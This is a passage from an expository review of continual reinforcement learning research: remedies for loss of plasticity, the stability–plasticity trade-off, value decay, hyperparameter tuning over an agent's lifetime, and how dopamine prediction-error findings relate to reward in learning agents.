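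They also tested the method in reinforcement learning, training a separate agent on each of six Atari games. The agents used Rainbow, an improved version of Q-learning with a neural network. Adding firing-rate control to layer normalisation gave the highest average score in four games and tied for the highest in the other two. In Phoenix, for example, the agent's improvement over random play was 7.4 times a human's, compared with 6.3 times for layer normalisation alone and 3.6 times for layer normalisation with continual backpropagation. With only five runs per agent, the difference between 7.4 and 6.3 could be due to chance. The agents also never switched games, so these results are little evidence of how the method would work when an agent's task changes.

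Another approach is to use units that can't die. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, so some gradient always gets through. Lillo and Cheney trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with 11 kinds of unit. When all the classes were available together, ordinary ReLUs reached 72.1% accuracy and a leaky version with a randomly varying slope reached 73.7%. When the classes arrived in sequence, they reached 24.4% and 33.0%. Forgetting may account for part of the drop in both. The best slopes were between about 0.6 and 0.9, far steeper than the usual leak. With slopes near zero, about 45% of units were inactive, and with slopes near 1, training became unstable.

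A unit with a slope of exactly 1 is linear. Deep linear networks don't seem to lose plasticity, but they can't learn complicated functions. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues (2025) let each unit learn how much of a linear term to add where its slope would otherwise be close to zero. This kept plasticity on all five main benchmarks, while each of the other nonlinear methods lost it on at least one. L2, for instance, lost plasticity when they repeatedly shuffled the labels of a set of images.

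### When the ant stops experimenting

The ant may have lost plasticity largely because its actions became less varied. Its PPO policy draws each action from a bell curve, and the network sets the centre μ (mu). The spread σ (sigma) determines how much the agent experiments. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) show that learning becomes unstable as σ approaches zero, in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*.

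A single action a shows why. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on μ, the log-probability of the action is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²). Its slope with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², and its curvature has size 1/σ². A typical action is about σ away from μ, so the slope is usually about 1/σ in size. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradients grow about tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold, so a previously safe learning rate can overshoot badly. Grieco and colleagues prove similar bounds for PPO under some conditions. When they repeatedly reset σ while training a simulated robot arm, gradients and curvature changed roughly as predicted.

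They then repeated the ant experiment with 100 runs per method. Reward collapsed when σ did, and the remedies that prevented the collapse also kept σ larger. To test whether σ was responsible, they recorded how it changed in the runs with L2 and imposed the same schedule on ordinary PPO. This worked about as well as L2, even though it did nothing to keep the weights small. They also let σ shrink while reducing the learning rate in proportion to σ². The smaller steps stopped the reward from collapsing but didn't restore the agent's ability to adapt, and its reward stayed just above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000.

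Grieco and colleagues also found a different ranking of the remedies. Dohare and colleagues had compared agents whose actions still varied at random. Grieco and colleagues instead made each trained agent always take its central action, as engineers often do in deployment, and continual backpropagation with L2 then scored 20% lower than L2 alone.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ can fully explain why the remedies work. This is well supported for the ant, but it can't be true in general, because the networks in Continual ImageNet have no σ and still lose plasticity. The ant apparently needed to keep exploring. The same was true of a robot arm that had learned to reach targets and then had to reach them with one joint locked. Resetting σ to 1 let the arm adapt within 100 rounds of training in simulation, faster than rewarding varied actions did. On a real arm, the reset policy also did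 better across 50 targets, although the researchers tested only one trained policy per method.

### Resets and singular-value clipping

The crudest way to restore plasticity is to reset the network. The agent keeps its stored experience but periodically replaces its weights with new random ones and relearns from that experience. This removes dead units, large weights and any bias towards early experience, but it also erases whatever the network had learned.

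Kastner and colleagues designed a gentler intervention, SingularClip, to correct a fault that develops in a network's weight matrices during training. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches the input in different directions. During training, some of these factors grow while others shrink towards zero. The error signal that trains earlier layers passes back through the same matrix, so if the factors are 5 and 0.01, a signal in the second direction arrives 500 times weaker than an equally strong one in the first. This does little harm while the task needs only the strong directions, but a new task may need the weak ones.

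Kastner and colleagues tested whether this imbalance causes slow learning by building it into networks before training. They set a chosen number of singular values to 1 and the rest to about 0.00001. The fewer large values a network had, the more steps it took to learn a set of handwritten digits. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that the time needed to learn a new task can grow with the logarithm of the imbalance.

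SingularClip periodically raises every singular value below 1/c to 1/c and lowers every value above c to c. With c = 2, the values 5, 1 and 0.01 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and after clipping the largest value is always at most 4 times the smallest. Clipping doesn't change the directions. No other way of bringing all the values into this range changes the weights less, as measured by the sum of squared changes. Methods that limit only the largest singular value don't prevent imbalance, because the smallest can still shrink.

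SingularClip had higher average training accuracy than all six other methods on five sequences of picture-labelling tasks. Kastner and colleagues clipped once per task in these tests, which requires knowing how long a task lasts. Resetting did especially badly when a single task was too short for a fresh network to learn.

Neither resetting nor clipping always helps. Kastner and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns a policy and value estimates from stored experience. With one gradient update per environment step, the plain agent, which already had layer normalisation, did better than agents with resets or clipping. Both methods became more useful with four or eight updates per step, because training harder on the same data makes loss of plasticity more likely. Clipping did better than resetting at every update rate. When the task was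 to get a humanoid robot to stand, agents typically needed 400,000 steps to earn any reward, so with one update per step, agents that were reset every 200,000 steps never earned any.

### Noisy sensors and actions

Most tests of these remedies use simulators without noise, while real robots have imprecise sensors and motors. Random errors that average to zero should cancel out over time if the agent gives early and late experience equal weight. But if the agent has lost plasticity, later experience may not cancel the errors it learned early on.

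Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with soft actor-critic agents on three simulated walking and running tasks. At intervals, they measured how well the agent's value network could learn a small extra task, in which the targets were its own current predictions plus random offsets:

plasticity = (loss before training − loss after training) / loss before training

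If a fixed amount of training lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The offsets keep the starting loss about the same at every stage, so measurements from different times are comparable.

Sensor noise made loss of plasticity worse on the two harder tasks, especially the one where a four-legged robot had to run. Most agents that failed to learn this task had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more noise led to more such failures. But on the easiest task, where a two-legged robot had to run, noise left the networks more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise kept these agents from settling too early on simple behaviour. Noise in the agents' actions had similar effects, but only at the highest level tested.

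Resets helped most when the sensors were noisy, and their advantage over plain soft actor-critic grew with the noise. Combining resets with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of sensor noise, but better under action noise. In the hardest setting, a humanoid walking with very noisy sensors, none of the remedies made much difference.

Some of the worst failures came directly from value estimates growing out of control, as the plain agent's did in the four-legged robot with very noisy sensors. Each Q-learning-style update builds on earlier estimates, so one overestimate can lead to another. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that this instability was catastrophic, while loss of plasticity by itself tended to reduce performance only gradually. Huge value estimates can also damage plasticity, and an agent that has learned nothing useful collects poor data, so low plasticity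 scores alone can't establish what went wrong first in a failed agent.

### Does scale protect language models?

Larger networks lost plasticity more slowly in Dohare and colleagues' tests with scrambled digits, so the problem might not matter for today's large models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They used eight language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained the models to predict text in eight languages in turn, from English to Russian, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

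At first, training on other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the one with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a formula for when it starts:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.827

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. A model ten times as large can train for only 6.7 times as long before the decline begins. By this formula, the decline begins after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with a billion parameters, and after about 9 trillion tokens for one with seven billion. Springer and colleagues had earlier found that models with a billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while models with seven billion showed no consistent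 sign of this at 2 trillion.

Scale therefore seems to delay the loss of plasticity without preventing it. The formula is based on eight small models, two of which fit it poorly, so its predictions for models thousands of times larger are very uncertain. The effect was also so small that differences between languages often hid it, and the researchers had to smooth their measurements to find when it began.

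Three of the smaller models lost plasticity even without switching languages, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight. The largest of the three took longer to fall below its first score on the mixture, at 475 billion tokens compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages one at a time.

The usual warning signs were unreliable here too. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while performance on Vietnamese got worse. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity of the three studied most closely, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant.

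Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues didn't test remedies, and all their models already had a standard penalty on large weights. They cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that a stronger penalty can make language models more plastic while raising their loss in initial training.

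## Whether stability and plasticity must be traded

Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg posed the stability–plasticity dilemma in the 1980s. Meinert and colleagues describe it as a learner's need to take in new experience without destabilising useful existing knowledge. If a mouse adjusts fully to each new trip, it soon loses what earlier trips taught it, but if it protects everything it knows, it can't learn where the food is now.

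The claim that one ability must be paid for with the other rests on three premises:

1. One limited set of parameters holds both old and new knowledge.
2. Learning something new changes those parameters.
3. The change harms the old knowledge.

The first premise is false for progressive networks, which give each task its own weights and grow with every task. It also overstates the role of limited capacity. In the maze experiments described earlier, one network had enough capacity for all three tasks but still forgot when it trained on them in turn. Meinert and colleagues point out that spare capacity isn't enough, because the learner still has to determine which estimates should last and which should follow current conditions. They cite Anand and Precup, who showed that the conflict arises even in a table with a separate entry for each situation. For example, if the hedge's value changes from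 1 to 0, its single entry can't hold both values.

The second premise needn't hold for the parameters that matter. In a gated linear network, each unit has several sets of weights, and a fixed rule selects one set according to the input. If winter and summer inputs select different sets, learning about winter doesn't change the summer weights. Meinert and colleagues describe these networks as strongly resistant to forgetting, even without task labels. The evidence comes from prediction problems and from simple choices that don't affect later steps, so it doesn't yet show whether the same holds for an agent in a persistent environment.

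The third premise fails when a change is harmless. The mouse that guessed the number of berries as b + c × winter could learn about winter by changing c alone, which left its summer guess correct. Some changes also correct errors. If someone has cut down the hedge, the mouse loses no useful knowledge by lowering the hedge's value to zero.

A real conflict remains when the same parameter has to give different answers at different times.

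### One estimate and one step size

The simplest learner keeps a single estimate V of the reward from one action, and updates it after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

If the average reward suddenly changes by d, the estimate is wrong by d. Each update then removes a fraction α of the remaining error on average, so the expected error after k updates is (1 − α)ᵏ × d. It halves in about 7 updates when α = 0.1 and in about 69 when α = 0.01.

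A small step size gives a steadier estimate in return. Suppose the average reward stays the same but individual rewards vary around it with variance s². The new estimate is (1 − α)V + αr, so once the variance v of the estimate has settled, it must satisfy

v = (1 − α)²v + α²s²

and therefore v = s² × α/(2 − α). With α = 0.1 the variance of the estimate is 5.3% of the noise variance, and with α = 0.01 it is 0.5%. No constant step size gives both the faster adjustment and the steadier estimate.

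To see how much error this causes, suppose a hedge yields an average of 2 berries per trip in wet weather and 1 in dry weather, with a variance of 1 around each average, and the weather switches every 100 trips. The table gives the average squared difference between the mouse's estimate and the true average.

| Step size | Trips to halve an error | One estimate for all weather | One estimate for each kind of weather |
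|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

With a single estimate, the slow mouse is usually out of date and the fast mouse overreacts to lucky and unlucky trips. The best compromise is a step size of about 0.095, which gives an error of 0.105.

### Recognising the conditions

The last column assumes that the mouse can see the weather and keeps a separate estimate for each kind of weather. A switch then requires no relearning, so the mouse can use a small step size, and its error falls to 0.005, about 95% less than with the best single estimate. Some conflict between stability and plasticity remains, because if the wet-weather average itself changed, a mouse with a step size of 0.01 would need 69 wet trips to correct half the error.

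The advantage shrinks if the mouse has to infer the weather from the berries. If the noise follows a bell curve, each trip adds 0.5 on average to the log-odds of the correct weather, so it takes about six trips to go from even odds to 20 to 1. If the mouse uses and updates the wrong estimate for six trips after every switch, its average squared error is about 0.06. This is still lower than 0.105, but most of the remaining error now comes from failing to recognise the weather.

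Meinert and colleagues discuss work by Kessler and colleagues on failures of this kind, in tasks where the same observation calls for opposite actions. The agent built by Kessler and colleagues had a separate output layer, or head, for each task and used rewards to identify which head applied. This made it possible to tell a lost policy from one the agent had failed to select. But the method required knowing during training when tasks changed, and adding a head for each new task.

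Caccia and colleagues' agent, 3RL, uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to summarise recent observations, actions and rewards. The agent infers its task from this summary and has no separate heads. Its policy needs no task labels to act, but its replay method still separates current experience from old.

### Fast and slow learning systems

Combining a fast learner with a slow one can also ease the conflict. The usual biological model is complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly published in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus learns quickly, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many experiences have in common. Replay mixes new experiences with old ones so that no single experience changes the neocortex much.

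Anand and Precup built a simple version for reinforcement learning. Each action's value is the sum of a permanent part, which changes slowly, and a transient part, which quickly learns corrections for current conditions. In the weather example, the permanent part could settle near 1.5 berries while the transient part moved between +0.5 and −0.5. Learning faster would still make the transient part noisier, but if it faded to zero between spells, it would have to cover only half the distance after a switch.

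Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, use a chain of up to nine learners instead of two. They take the design from a model of how a single synapse stabilises its strength, which Benna and Fusi published in 2016, and so from a different biological process than the exchange between hippocampus and neocortex. One can picture the model as a row of beakers joined by tubes. Each weight in the network has its own row, and the level in the first beaker is the weight that the agent uses. Gradient descent changes only this level, and liquid then flows between neighbours:

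uₖ ← uₖ + (1/Cₖ) × [gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)]

Here uₖ is the level in beaker k, Cₖ is the beaker's capacity and gₖ is the width of the tube to the next one. In the version Chua and colleagues analyse, each beaker has twice the capacity of the one before and each tube is half as wide, so the rate of change falls fourfold at each step. The ninth beaker is then about 65,000 times slower than the first. A brief change in the first beaker barely reaches the slow ones, which gradually pull the first beaker's level back towards its long-run value, but a lasting change eventually spreads to all of them.

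They apply this chain to successor features, which separate what an agent expects to happen from how much it likes it. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation, such as the number of berries or the amount of open ground. The successor features ψ (psi) of an action are the totals of each feature that the agent expects to meet after taking it, with later ones counted for less. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value is the same weighted sum of these totals:

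Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

Suppose going to the hedge leads to a discounted total of 5 berries and 2 stretches of open ground. If a berry is worth 1 and a stretch of open ground −0.5, the value is 5 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 4. When an owl moves in and open ground becomes worth −2, the value drops to 1 at once, and the mouse doesn't have to relearn where the path leads. If a flood moves the path, however, the successor features have to change.

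Chua and colleagues studied changes of this second kind. They simulated four bodies, from a two-legged runner to a humanoid, and varied each one's mass in a noisy wave over 2 million training steps. In a second test, an agent moved through four rooms on a slippery floor, where a random action replaced the chosen one with a probability that varied between 0 and 0.45. One box gave a reward of +1 and another −1, and the two rewards swapped every 5 million frames.

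Agents that protected old weights, including those using elastic weight consolidation, earned more reward than agents that re-initialised some of their weights. The chain of successor features did best overall, and chains with at least six levels generally beat shorter ones. Larger ordinary networks still did worse, so extra parameters alone don't explain the result. But the advantage of successor features over ordinary Q-values depended on the kind of change. When the mass varied only mildly, a chain of ordinary Q-values did better. It also did better on the two most complex bodies when the changes didn't follow a regular wave. Under a third, random kind of drift, the two versions performed about equally.

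Chua and colleagues conclude that stability is often the main bottleneck when the world changes gradually. Their results support a narrower claim, because they measured reward, not plasticity directly. Continual backpropagation generally did no better than the plain agent, and it collapsed on the humanoid. However, a remedy for lost plasticity can't help much if the agent hasn't lost any, and 2 million steps may have been too few for the loss to appear. In Dohare and colleagues' ant experiment with fixed friction, which used a different algorithm, reward rose for about 3 million steps before it fell. Chua and colleagues also varied body mass in a regular wave, so old masses kept returning, which favours an agent that remembers.

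### Choosing among several value networks

Jang and Kim (2025), in *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants*, keep several learners side by side and let the most reliable ones have more influence. They base the design on evidence that the human prefrontal cortex shifts control between different ways of valuing actions according to their recent prediction errors. Their agent has five networks, each of which learns with a different variant of deep Q-learning (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. A network's reliability depends on its loss L and a setting T:

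reliability of network i = exp(−Lᵢ/T) / Σ exp(−Lⱼ/T)

If two networks have losses of 1 and 2 and T is 1, their reliabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The agent smooths these reliabilities over time, uses them as weights to average the networks' action values, and takes the action with the highest average. It also tends to train each network on the experiences that network already predicts best, which keeps the networks different.

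The agent played 26 Atari games. The goal of the game, the share of actions replaced with random ones, or both changed every 200,000 steps. The agent had the highest score in 50.5% of comparisons, compared with 22.6% for a version with five identical, more advanced networks, 16.3% for an older ensemble method and 10.6% for a single advanced network.

The arbitration itself seems to have contributed little. When Jang and Kim replaced it with a random choice among the five networks, the agent performed about as well. 51% of the time, the two networks with the highest reliability matched the ones that had done best when trained alone, compared with 41% for shuffled rankings. A network may predict its rewards accurately while playing badly, so low prediction error is an imperfect guide to which network should control the agent. The gains probably came more from having varied networks and from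 how the agent divided the training data among them. Win rates can't show whether an agent did well because it remembered an earlier block or because it learned the new one quickly.

### Forgetting on purpose

The systems above try to keep old knowledge available, but sometimes an agent does better by discarding it. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, start from models of rodent behaviour in which the values of actions that the animal doesn't choose gradually fade. Their agent learns as usual, but it also picks situations at random and pulls their values towards a baseline b:

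Q(s,a) ← (1 − η)Q(s,a) + ηb

Here η (eta) is the forgetting rate. Because the agent picks situations from everywhere, a value fades if no new experience keeps restoring it.

Störck and colleagues derive when this should help. Suppose the agent last updated a value τ (tau) steps ago, when its error was ε, and the true value changes by at most Δ per step. The error of the remembered value is then at most S = |ε| + Δτ. The error of the baseline is D, its distance from the current true value. If forgetting happens at every step, the total error is at most

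(1 − (1 − η)^τ) × D + (1 − η)^τ × S

This bound is a weighted average of D and S, so the agent minimizes it by forgetting completely if S is larger than D and not forgetting at all if S is smaller. For example, if the baseline is 0 and the oak is now worth 4, D is 4. If the mouse's estimate for the oak was off by 0.5 on its last visit and the true value changes by at most 0.01 per trip, S exceeds D after 350 trips. The rule is hard to apply exactly, because the mouse would need to know the oak's current value to calculate D. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which the value has drifted as far as possible in one direction. Störck and colleagues therefore use partial forgetting.

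They tested it on six tasks with 10 runs each. In three, a force or a mass gradually decreased and never recovered, and in the other three the goal switched between two targets. The table shows average reward per episode over all of training. The plain agent is DQN or soft actor-critic, depending on the task, and PPO learns only from fresh experience.

| Task | Plain agent | With value decay | With resets | PPO |
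|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 475.5 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 945.0 | 984.1 | 911.0 | 860.1 |
| Driving up a hill | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −147.8 |
| Choosing a box | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Landing, continuous controls | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| Landing, discrete controls | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 24.1 |

Value decay improved on the plain agent in every task and had the best average rank, but its lead in the ranking wasn't statistically significant. PPO beat it in four of the six tasks.

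Value decay also improved on the plain agent when nothing changed, in every task except choosing a box, so its gains didn't all come from removing outdated knowledge. One reason is that it keeps value estimates from growing too high. In the hill task, the agent loses 1 point at every step, so all true values are negative, yet the plain agent came to expect large positive rewards near the goal. Decay also pulls estimates toward 0, which is higher than any true value in this task. This makes neglected situations look attractive and encourages the agent to explore as its engine weakens.

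These results are compatible with those of Chua and colleagues. In their main tests, old body masses kept returning, so memory was useful, while a weakening engine never recovers. In the box task the old target did return, but the two boxes looked the same before and after each switch. The agent couldn't tell from what it saw which old values applied, so it got less benefit from remembering them.

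### When lost plasticity buys nothing

A small step size makes an agent adapt slowly but gives it a steadier estimate. Dead units may also slow a network's adaptation, but without that benefit. If loss of plasticity worked like a small step size, it should make an agent less sensitive to noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp found the opposite on their two harder tasks. Resets made agents more robust to noisy sensors, so the loss of plasticity on those tasks made the network worse at learning without protecting it from random errors.

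Some changes improve plasticity without affecting forgetting much. In *Examining Bio-Inspired Approaches for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Mastikhina (2024) tested four brain-inspired changes to soft actor-critic on simulated robots. One of them penalised large weights and strong unit outputs to imitate the brain's limited energy supply. It helped a four-legged robot and a humanoid learn to run after they had learned to walk. None of the four changes significantly reduced catastrophic forgetting on a sequence of robot-arm tasks. Plasticity and forgetting were measured on different tasks, so the results don't prove that the robots became more plastic without losing old skills, but there is no sign that they had to lose them. CLEAR provides more direct evidence, since it learned a new maze task equally well at different points in training while keeping its skill at the old ones.

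It is often hard to tell whether an agent has traded plasticity for stability or simply lost plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) notes that nobody knows the precise cause of plasticity loss, so researchers commonly use performance as a stand-in for plasticity. But low reward could also come from forgetting, poor exploration or a failure to recognise the task. A better test would compare agents at several stages of training on both new and old tasks. If an agent gets worse at learning new tasks and its old skills become neither better nor more resistant to noise, it has lost plasticity without gaining stability.

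According to Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, formal work by Abel and colleagues turns the stability-plasticity dilemma into a trade-off between plasticity, defined as how far observations influence an agent's actions, and empowerment, defined as how far its actions influence later observations. Lucas and Precup show that an agent can in principle plan to maximise this kind of plasticity, much as it would plan to maximise reward. But empowerment is different from keeping old skills. A caged mouse may remember every path in the wood while having almost no influence on what it sees, so a trade-off between plasticity and empowerment wouldn't show that learning requires forgetting.

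### Tuning an agent over its whole lifetime

In the weather example, the best single step size was 0.095 because the weather switched every 100 trips and the noise had a variance of 1. A designer could choose this number only by knowing both facts or by trying many step sizes over the mouse's entire life. If the designer sees only the first 50 trips, all in wet weather, the best step size for those trips is about 0.25, because the mouse starts with an estimate of 0 and has to learn quickly. Over a lifetime of changing weather, a step size of 0.25 gives an error of 0.17, compared with 0.105 for a step size of 0.095.

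In their position paper against lifetime tuning, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues report that when researchers tune each algorithm over its whole lifetime, all the algorithms succeed about equally. When tuning is limited to part of the lifetime, algorithms designed for continual learning do better than standard ones. Lifetime tuning therefore hides the failures that continual learning research is meant to fix.

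An earlier version of the work, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024), describes how this happens. In one test, an agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. The researchers chose settings using the first 100,000 steps and then ran the agent for 10 million. It learned quickly, but its performance collapsed after the tuning period. The short tuning had selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the full run selected 0.0001. Short tuning also tended to select less exploration.

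Unforeseen changes can't fully explain the collapse, because the agent had already met ten swaps during tuning, and performance also collapsed on a pole-balancing task whose rules never changed. Several remedies for lost plasticity reduced the damage, as did combining permanent and transient values, but no remedy worked on every task. Layer normalisation did consistently well at balancing the pole but failed in a large grid world where the rewards of some objects changed every 150,000 steps.

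The limit of 1% of a lifetime is arguably arbitrary and harsh, since an engineer may have a simulator or records from similar machines. Results did improve as the tuning period grew. But the simulator or records also have to resemble what the agent will face later. In supervised learning, Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tuned methods on one dataset and tested them on another with the same number of tasks. In more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their published results.

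The objection applies to the evidence on both sides of the dilemma. Chua and colleagues tried several strengths of weight protection in their own test environments and kept the best one. Störck and colleagues tried several forgetting rates and baselines, and chose baselines of 5 for the box-choosing task, −50 for the landing task with continuous controls, and 0 for the other four tasks.

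## Reward and the dopamine signal

An agent that can keep learning also needs rewards worth learning from. Animals are an obvious source of ideas, since a mouse stays motivated all its life without anyone updating its goals. Much of what neuroscientists know about reward comes from studying dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence many others at once. But "reward" has several meanings, and we can learn more about some of them than others from the dopamine results.

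### Four things called reward

Suppose a mouse searches a hedge and eats a berry. "Reward" could then mean any of the following:

- the event, which is the berry reaching the mouse's mouth
- the primary reward, an innate signal that the brain computes from the event and the state of the body
- the learned value, which is how much reward the mouse has come to expect from the hedge
- the reward prediction error, which is the gap between what the mouse found and what it expected

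If the mouse is hungry, the berry might have a primary reward of 1. If the mouse expected 0.6 and no more food will follow, the prediction error is 0.4. After a large meal, the same berry might have a primary reward of only 0.1. If the mouse still expects 0.6, the error is −0.5, although the event is the same. A programmer who writes "1 for a berry" treats the event and the primary reward as one thing, which causes no problems unless the agent has something like hunger.

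### The response moves from juice to cue

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons in macaques with the errors in temporal difference learning, the family of algorithms that includes Q-learning. According to Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55% to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, such as a drop of juice, or after a cue that predicted a reward. These neurons didn't respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

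The prediction-error formula, r + γV(next) − V(now), gives this pattern. Suppose a light comes on, a short wait follows, and then the monkey gets juice worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the monkey eventually learns a value of 1 for the wait and 0.9 for the light. The time before the light keeps a value near 0, because the light comes rarely and without warning. The errors are then:

| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, juice omitted |
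|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Wait begins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice is due | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81 because it signals a coming reward and nothing predicted it. The juice produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0 because it is now fully predicted. Over repeated trials, the error moves back from the juice to the light, as value spread back along the path to the oak in the earlier example. *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* describes a gradual shift of this kind in monkeys.

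*Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which the chance of reward rose towards the end. The responses of monkey dopamine neurons closely followed the calculated prediction errors from step to step.

Other experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning by using blocking, an effect Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a tone already predicts food perfectly and the experimenter adds a light, the rat learns little about the light, because the food causes no prediction error. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats during this kind of training, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa also cite experiments in which briefly silencing the neurons had the same effect as a negative prediction error.

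Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate can fall only slightly. Suppose juice arrives half the time, so the prediction errors are +0.5 and −0.5. These average to zero, but if the neurons show negative errors at a fifth of their size, the recorded average is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, showed that this asymmetry can make average firing appear to rise before an uncertain reward. Other researchers had interpreted the rise as a signal of uncertainty itself.

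### What dopamine doesn't tell a designer

The formula shows how to update values once r is known, but it works for any r. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. If its reward were +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same algorithm would get better at losing.

Byrnes argues that primary rewards come mainly from the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger and thirst. The cortex and basal ganglia do most of the learning from these rewards. The midbrain is part of the brainstem, so the distinction is more about function than location. He claims that almost nobody in the part of neuroscience closest to AI studies primary rewards, and that reinforcement learning textbooks likewise spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and hundreds of pages on how to maximise reward.

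This is Byrnes's impression of the field, and "almost nobody" is probably too strong, since some researchers model rewards based on bodily needs. But I think he is right about the balance of research. Dopamine recordings can still reveal something about primary reward, because r is part of the error. For example, Dudhabhate and Costa cite a finding that making a food less desirable immediately reduces the dopamine response to it. The recordings show that the reward changed, but not how the brain computed it or whether an artificial agent should have a similar reward.

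Some neuroscientists object to calling the brain a reinforcement learner. Byrnes reports two objections from Eli Sennesh. The first is that the term suggests reward is something in the environment, whereas the brain constructs it from internal signals. The second is that it suggests the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes replies that AI researchers would call a brain-like algorithm reinforcement learning if they saw its code, and that psychologists used the term before computer scientists did.

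This dispute seems to be mostly about words. Sutton and Barto already count the machinery that computes reward as part of the environment, even when it is inside the head, and reinforcement learning doesn't require discounting. But a definition broad enough to avoid both objections includes some very simple learners. In one kind of experiment, an insect's leg with no connection to a brain received a shock whenever it hung low enough to touch salt water. Another animal's leg, also disconnected from the brain, received shocks at the same times, whatever its position. The first leg later avoided the shock more often.

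### Refinements to the theory

Khetarpal and colleagues cite Daw and Touretzky's 2000 suggestion that average reward fits human studies better than discounted reward. The classic dopamine recordings can't easily distinguish the two, because models based on either one predict that the dopamine response moves from the juice to the cue.

A single value also can't distinguish a steady reward from a gamble with the same average. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons encode a distribution of possible rewards, and reported supporting evidence from mice. In their theory, some neurons give more weight to positive errors and others to negative ones. Suppose a hedge has 1 berry half the time and none otherwise. An estimate V that learns from positive errors at rate α⁺ and from negative errors at rate α⁻ stops drifting when α⁺(1 − V) = α⁻V, so V = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). If α⁺ is three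 times α⁻, the estimate settles around 0.75, or around 0.25 if the rates are reversed. With a steady half berry per trip, both estimates would settle at 0.5, so the differences between neurons carry information about risk.

Dudhabhate and Costa report that the prediction-error pattern is clearest in dopamine neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Many other dopamine neurons don't show it.

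Even dopamine neurons that usually signal reward prediction error can respond when one reward replaces another of similar value. If a mouse expects a berry worth 1 and finds a nut worth 1, the ordinary prediction error is zero. Several groups therefore propose that different neurons track separate values or features. The berry error would then be −1 and the nut error +1. An agent that learns successor features, the expected totals of each feature, needs a separate error for each one.

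Dopamine can also support learning without any reward, which is a harder problem for the theory. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats learned how events were related. The rats associated cues with the events that followed, including events that had no value, but the cues didn't acquire value of their own. Dopamine might still signal prediction errors, but those errors would have to include more than reward.

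### Looking back from the reward

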